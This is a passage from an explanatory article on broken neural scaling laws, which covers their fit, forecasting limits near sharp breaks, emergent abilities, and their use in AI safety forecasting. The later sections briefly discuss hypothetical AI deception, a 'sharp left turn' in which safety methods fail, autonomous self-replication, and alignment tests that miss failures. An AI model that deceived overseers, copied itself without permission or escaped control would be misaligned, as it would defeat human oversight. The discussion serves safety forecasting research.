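Lee and colleagues argue that fitting a single curve is risky because the same data can be consistent with very different future performance. In their simplest example, performance is flat, which could mean either that it has reached its limit or that a sharp improvement is still to come.

A BNSL can represent either possibility. Suppose the error is 0.75 at every scale from x = 10 to x = 1,000. One curve that fits stays at its floor, a = 0.75. Another has a = 0, b = 0.75, c0 = 0 and a break at d1 = 10,000, with c1 = 0.5 and f1 = 0.2. At x = 1,000 its value is 0.75 × (1 + 0.1^5)^(-0.1), which differs from 0.75 by less than one part in 500,000. At x = 1,000,000 it is 0.075, a tenth of the first curve's value.

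More training runs at the same scales wouldn't settle the matter, because the difference is too small for any realistic amount of averaging to reveal. But if 0.75 is the error rate of random guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test, the network has learned nothing useful for the task yet, and the flat stretch is no evidence that it has reached a limit. That still wouldn't show where the break is, or whether there is one.

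Lee and colleagues also object that a BNSL fitted to data that end on a rise predicts an endless rise. Results for GPT-4 show how such a forecast can fail. On Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its odds rather than its outcome, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed this trend.

NSL-PFN avoids predicting an endless rise because every artificial curve in its training data that rises later turns down again. This built-in assumption improves its forecasts of double descent, but if a real curve kept getting worse, the network would tend to wrongly predict a recovery.

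For data that end on a fall, however, Lee and colleagues trained the network as if no further break would follow, because they consider unseen breaks too hard to predict and allowing for them would make the forecasts too uncertain. When they showed the network only the initial fall of a double-descent curve, it failed to predict the rise. NSL-PFN thus improves on BNSL mainly where the data already contain signs of what comes next.

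### From loss to accuracy

The tests so far mostly extend a curve from its own earlier points. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead used BNSL to predict a language model's accuracy on particular tasks from its loss on ordinary text. They fitted one curve per task to the histories of 144 training runs, then applied it to other runs. Caballero and colleagues had included an example with upstream performance on the horizontal axis, but their benchmark used the amount of training data on that axis.

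Hu and colleagues tested how well three methods predict a model's accuracy over the last 80% of training: BNSL, a logistic curve (an S-shaped formula that runs from guessing level to a ceiling) and their own neural network, NeuNeu. They gave BNSL and the logistic curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to predict first. They instead gave NeuNeu the accuracies from the first 20% of training and the probabilities that the model assigned to individual words at that point.

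The study covers 66 tasks, and its main table reports ten results, one of which combines the many subjects of the exam-style test MMLU. BNSL was more accurate than the logistic curve on four of the ten (BoolQ, HellaSwag, PIQA and SocialIQA). Averaged over all ten, the two were nearly tied, with mean errors of 3.5 and 3.6 percentage points, compared with 1.8 for NeuNeu. BNSL did slightly better than NeuNeu on BoolQ, but on MMLU it did slightly worse than predicting the average accuracy of the training runs.

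For both formulas, the error was about four times as high on model families that weren't in the fitting data as on new random seeds of families that were. The new families were Pythia, which comes in sizes up to 12 billion parameters, and OLMo-Hybrid, which isn't a pure transformer. The largest models in the fitting data had 1 billion parameters.

This is stronger evidence against reusing a loss-to-accuracy curve across model families than against using BNSL to extend a single curve. NeuNeu had some accuracies from the run it was predicting, and the two formulas had none. Hu and colleagues also tested a version of their network that used only those accuracies and no losses, and it achieved about 90% of NeuNeu's improvement over the logistic curve.

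One reason for the poor transfer may be that the relation between loss and accuracy is often irregular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. After they transformed the loss in a standard way, accuracy followed a straight line on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, performance either got worse as the loss fell, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern or had no trend.

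Experimental details could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy changed direction in one study but followed a clean trend in another that differed in details such as the number of answer choices. Even changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets appeared better.

The 39% includes only tasks with straight-line trends. A BNSL can also describe worsening performance, changes of direction and sudden jumps, so some of the other 28 tasks may still be predictable with enough data. Lourie and colleagues nevertheless cite BNSL when they explain that extrapolation fails in such cases because a formula that holds on one side of a break may not hold on the other. A more flexible formula wouldn't help with the tasks that showed no trend, though the cause is sometimes simple. BoolQ showed no trend in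 one study because the models covered too narrow a range of losses, but it did show one in the study with a wider range.

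## Forecasting emergent abilities and the response in AI safety

Caballero and colleagues extrapolated some curves that other researchers had called emergent and unpredictable. How relevant this is to forecasting new abilities depends on what "emergent" means.

### What counts as emergent

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They add that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. On their scaling curves, performance stays near chance up to some scale and then rises well above it. In an arithmetic test that included three-digit addition, for example, versions of GPT-3 scored almost zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) calls their definition the most used in the academic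 literature.

Caballero and colleagues count any curve with at least one break as emergent. That covers nearly every plot in their paper, including many in which performance improves steadily on both sides of a gentle bend. They call a break extreme if the slope changes a lot (a large c1) and abruptly (a small f), and their main example is four-digit addition.

Under this broad definition, BNSL has predicted emergence dozens of times. Under the definition of Wei and colleagues, an ability that could be predicted from smaller models wouldn't be emergent. Fitting a BNSL partly to models that already have the ability doesn't prove them wrong. The important question for safety is whether measurements from before a break can predict what will happen after it.

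Wei and colleagues give an example of how misleading such measurements can be. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of word meaning. GPT-3's developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the reason. But Google's PaLM, a model of the same general type, later did better than guessing, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

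### Jumps that depend on the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many jumps in ability come from the researcher's choice of metric. Suppose a five-digit answer counts as correct only if every digit is right, and that errors in different digits are independent. If accuracy per digit rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, which looks like a sudden gain in arithmetic. Quanta Magazine reported that when the three researchers scored addition digit by digit, larger models improved gradually.

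Where this explanation holds, a forecaster can extrapolate the smoother measure and convert the result into the score of interest. Wei and colleagues had already found that, on six BIG-Bench tasks, the loss improved among small models whose scores were still close to guessing, but they couldn't tell from this at what scale the scores would start to rise. They also noted that some classification tasks show jumps, although such tasks have no partly correct answers that could go uncredited.

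Some jumps remain under smoother metrics. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du and colleagues (2024) plotted results on two collections of exam questions against the loss in pre-training, the initial training on general text. They used accuracy, the probability given to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the predicted probabilities. All three began to improve clearly only when the loss fell below a threshold. Du and colleagues therefore redefined an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher pre-training loss but present in models with lower loss, whether or not it was predictable. Predicting when a model will gain such an ability still requires knowing the task's threshold as well as forecasting the loss, and the clearest evidence of the threshold comes from models that have already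 crossed it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same point. Researchers have also seen sharp transitions during single training runs, both in the loss on individual examples and in networks' internal representations. It remains unclear which changes in behaviour reflect a change in how a model works.

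*From Approximation to Emergence* recommends several checks before claiming emergence: using a continuous score, separating easy questions from hard ones, varying the prompts, removing worked examples from them, and looking for internal measures that change before the visible jump. These internal measures would be particularly useful to forecasters because they could make an apparently sharp break visible earlier.

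Caballero and colleagues plotted test loss on four-digit addition against the number of training steps, averaging over more than 600 seeds at each point. The BNSL they fitted had two breaks. Pass-or-fail scoring can't explain these breaks, because test loss is a continuous measure.

### The four-digit addition experiment

In their main addition experiment, Caballero and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer on different amounts of data, from 144 to 1,008 examples. Each run took less than two hours on one graphics processor, so they could run more than 1,000 seeds for each point. The curve has a sharp break at about 415 examples, after which it falls much more steeply.

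The extrapolations were accurate only if the fitting data included runs with at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the number at which the break occurs. The largest runs had 1,008 examples, so the accurate forecasts reached at most 1.4 times the largest number of examples used in the fit. The experiment shows that BNSL can predict how a sharp improvement continues when the fit includes networks already well into it.

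Caballero and colleagues tested whether noise was the obstacle by generating noise-free points from the fitted equation, as if they had averaged over infinitely many seeds. They still needed points up to about 415, very close to the break.

They draw three conclusions:

- If a curve has a sufficiently sharp break, the fitting data must extend to some minimum scale for a perfect extrapolation, even with infinitely many seeds.
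- If another sharp break lies far enough beyond the data, no current method can extrapolate past it.
- If a sharp break lies far enough below the largest fitting points, the points before it are often useless for the forecast.

### Why a sharp break gives so little warning

The bracket in the BNSL equation shows why. For the earlier example of a break at d1 = 1,000 with c1 = 0.4, the table gives the percentage by which the break lowers y, compared with the first power law continued unchanged.

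| x | f = 1 | f = 0.3 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.7% | 0.006% | 0.0000000004% |
| 500 | 15% | 1.1% | 0.004% |
| 800 | 21% | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Suppose the results of individual runs typically vary by 5%. At x = 100, averaging 30 runs reduces the uncertainty to below 1%, which is enough to detect the effect of the gentlest break. The effect of the sharpest break is 4 parts in 10^12, and reducing the noise to that size would take more than 10^20 runs.

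In principle, exact values over any stretch of the curve would determine all its constants. But even a simulation without noise can have a limit, because computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits. With f = 0.1, the effect of the break is too small to register below about x = 35, and a fitting routine would struggle to use it even at somewhat larger scales.

Detecting a bend in a scaling curve is also easier than predicting how the curve continues. With f = 1, a curve with a break at 1,000 and c1 = 0.4 differs by less than 0.1% at x = 100 from one with a break at 2,000 and c1 = 0.8, but it is almost four times as high at x = 100,000. If single runs vary by 5%, it takes about 3,000 runs at x = 100 just to reduce the noise in their average to the size of the difference there.

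Averaging over many random seeds may also make an ability look more predictable than it is in any one run. If each network suddenly learns to add, but after a slightly different amount of data, the average improves gradually. A company that trains only one very large model could still see a sudden jump.

### The same limit with several inputs

In the 2026 paper, Caballero and colleagues repeated the test with their unified law, using the 40-bit odd-or-even task mentioned earlier. Networks make no visible progress on this task for the first few hundred training steps. The researchers varied both network width and the number of steps, and averaged each point over more than 100 seeds.

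The unified law extrapolated the results accurately, in one case to scales ten times larger in several inputs at once. But tests on noiseless artificial data showed the same kind of limit as before. The law can forecast accurately beyond a break only if the region spanned by the fitting points comes close enough to the line where the break occurs.

This might give forecasters some choice about where to approach a break. A small network trained for a long time may come close to the same break as a large network trained briefly, and one of the two may be much cheaper to train. Forecasters would still have to know that the break exists.

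### Hopes for safety

In the ethics statement of the 2022 paper, Caballero and colleagues argue that BNSL could help people avoid unpleasant surprises by forecasting new abilities, such as reasoning, and new behaviours, such as deception. They write that older formulas have particular trouble with downstream performance, which includes many safety tests. They also consider it fairly likely that the "true" form of many, perhaps all, scaling curves is some kind of smoothly broken power law.

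*Broken Neural Scaling Laws* acknowledges that better forecasts could speed up work on AI capabilities more than work on safety, but argues that safety researchers could use the same equation to find out how their own methods scale. Its safety-relevant examples include the helpfulness of language models trained with human feedback and the resistance of image classifiers to inputs designed to fool them, both of which are easier to measure than deception.

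Caballero discussed these hopes in a November 2022 interview on the podcast *The Inside View*. One topic was the "sharp left turn", a hypothetical point at which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas while the methods that kept it safe stop working. A BNSL might predict this break if it were gradual, but forecasting a sharp one would require a very large number of runs from just before it.

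The interviewer asked whether training systems so close to a break could produce a deceptive one. Caballero thought this plausible, but said that the change doesn't become dramatic until after the break, and that with enough seeds forecasters don't need points from the steepest part. The noiseless simulation supports this, but in the real experiment the fit needed networks from well beyond the break, even with over 1,000 seeds per point.

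Caballero has also described alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, as a collection of inverse scaling problems, in which something eventually gets worse as scale increases. For example, AI systems might keep getting easier to understand and control for a long time, then get harder once they become more capable than humans. BNSL can represent such a reversal.

A reversal may come with more warning than a sudden improvement, because changes of direction seem to be gradual. For example, if the slope goes from −0.5 to +0.3, y is already 16% above the first power law at a tenth of the scale of the break. But the evidence for gradual reversals comes from cases such as overfitting and badly chosen training settings, and nobody knows whether controllability would also reverse gradually.

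Forecasting also requires a way to measure the property being forecast. Caballero said in another interview that it is hard even to find a test that would reveal whether a system is trying to deceive people. In their ICLR slides, Caballero and colleagues suggest that progress on alignment is probably limited by data and measurement, and progress on capabilities by compute. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a simple model in which measured alignment stays at 100% while actual alignment falls, because the tests miss some failures. A curve fitted to such measurements would be flat and miss the decline, whatever formula was used.

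### The main objection

One reader of the interview objected that the equation can't predict when the next break will occur. Caballero replied that it can if the break is smooth enough, though this takes a very large number of seeds, but not if the break is sharp. Sharp breaks are the most likely to surprise people.

The interviewer similarly conceded that the claim that BNSL can extrapolate up to the next sharp break depends heavily on having enough training runs. Caballero had estimated that this would take anywhere from ten to thousands of seeds. That is practical for a tiny network that learns addition in two hours, but not for a large language model. The interviewer wrote that the method was of purely theoretical interest for such models at the time.

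Forecasters can train many small models cheaply, but these runs alone aren't enough to forecast an ability that appears only at large scale, because they all lie far below the break.

### Use in safety forecasting

Safety forecasters seem to have made little use of BNSL. Its clearest endorsement came from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. In *Scaling laws literature review*, Villalobos (2023) judged M4 and BNSL the best options for describing how performance first rises above chance and later levels off, though he noted that BNSL has significantly more constants. He also listed the difficulty of predicting breaks from smaller-scale data among the field's surprising results. In machine learning more broadly, *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025) cites BNSL among the work that challenges the universality of simple scaling laws.

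Caballero promoted the equation to forecasters. Lukas Finnveden had fitted S-shaped curves to the benchmark scores of GPT-3 and PaLM, and found that GPT-4's average score on four benchmarks was on trend. GPT-4 did better than expected on one benchmark and worse on two. Caballero commented that S-shaped curves don't extrapolate accurately and recommended BNSL instead.

Finnveden replied that, as he understood it, this would mean plotting the logarithm of the distance from the maximum score, finding the last stretch of points that lie roughly on a line, and extending that line. He recognised that this would miss a slope that was still changing slowly. He worried mainly that his data were too noisy to draw a line through the last few points.

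He also understood what the disagreement was about. The kind of S-shaped curve he used ties how a model approaches the maximum score to how it first rose above guessing. A BNSL lets the two differ, so the early rise is less useful for predicting the later approach. This flexibility helps if the two are unrelated, but it leaves the forecaster with fewer informative data points.

Caballero also asked whether ARC, an AI safety organisation, had tried plotting autonomous replication against training compute. Autonomous replication means a model copies itself and keeps running without human help. Such a plot would apply scaling curves directly to safety, but if every model tested so far failed completely, the curve would be flat and ambiguous in the way described earlier.

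Current work often starts from simpler trends. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page tracks training compute, available data and hardware constraints, and its database covers more than 3,700 models. These figures can help forecasters estimate when developers will reach a given scale, but not what a model of that scale will be able to do.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) considers how long a trend will last when its causes are unknown. If rapid progress from scaling began in 2019, it has lasted about seven years, and a naive guess is that it will last about seven more. Under a simple assumption about how long trends last, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. The essay questions what that assumption means for AI, but the calculation does give the probability that a trend will change within a given period, which a fitted BNSL doesn't.

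*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* comes closest to what Caballero and colleagues hoped for. The paper proposes measuring, for each kind of risk, how much effort a safety method needs to meet a fixed target as models become more capable. It treats this effort as a power law, with a separate exponent for each risk, and shows that if the effort is really a sum of several power laws, an exponent estimated from small models will be too low.

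For example, suppose that the effort at capability N is N^0.5 + 0.001 N^1.5. The exponent is close to 0.5 among the smallest models, and extrapolating from them gives an effort of about 1,000 at N = 1,000,000, when the true value is about a million. The sum equals N^0.5 × (1 + N/1,000), a BNSL with one break at 1,000 and f = 1. This break is gradual enough that the effort is already 10% above the first power law at N = 100, so careful measurements could reveal the steepening well before the break. If the break were sharper but the same size, the early deviation would be much smaller and harder to detect.
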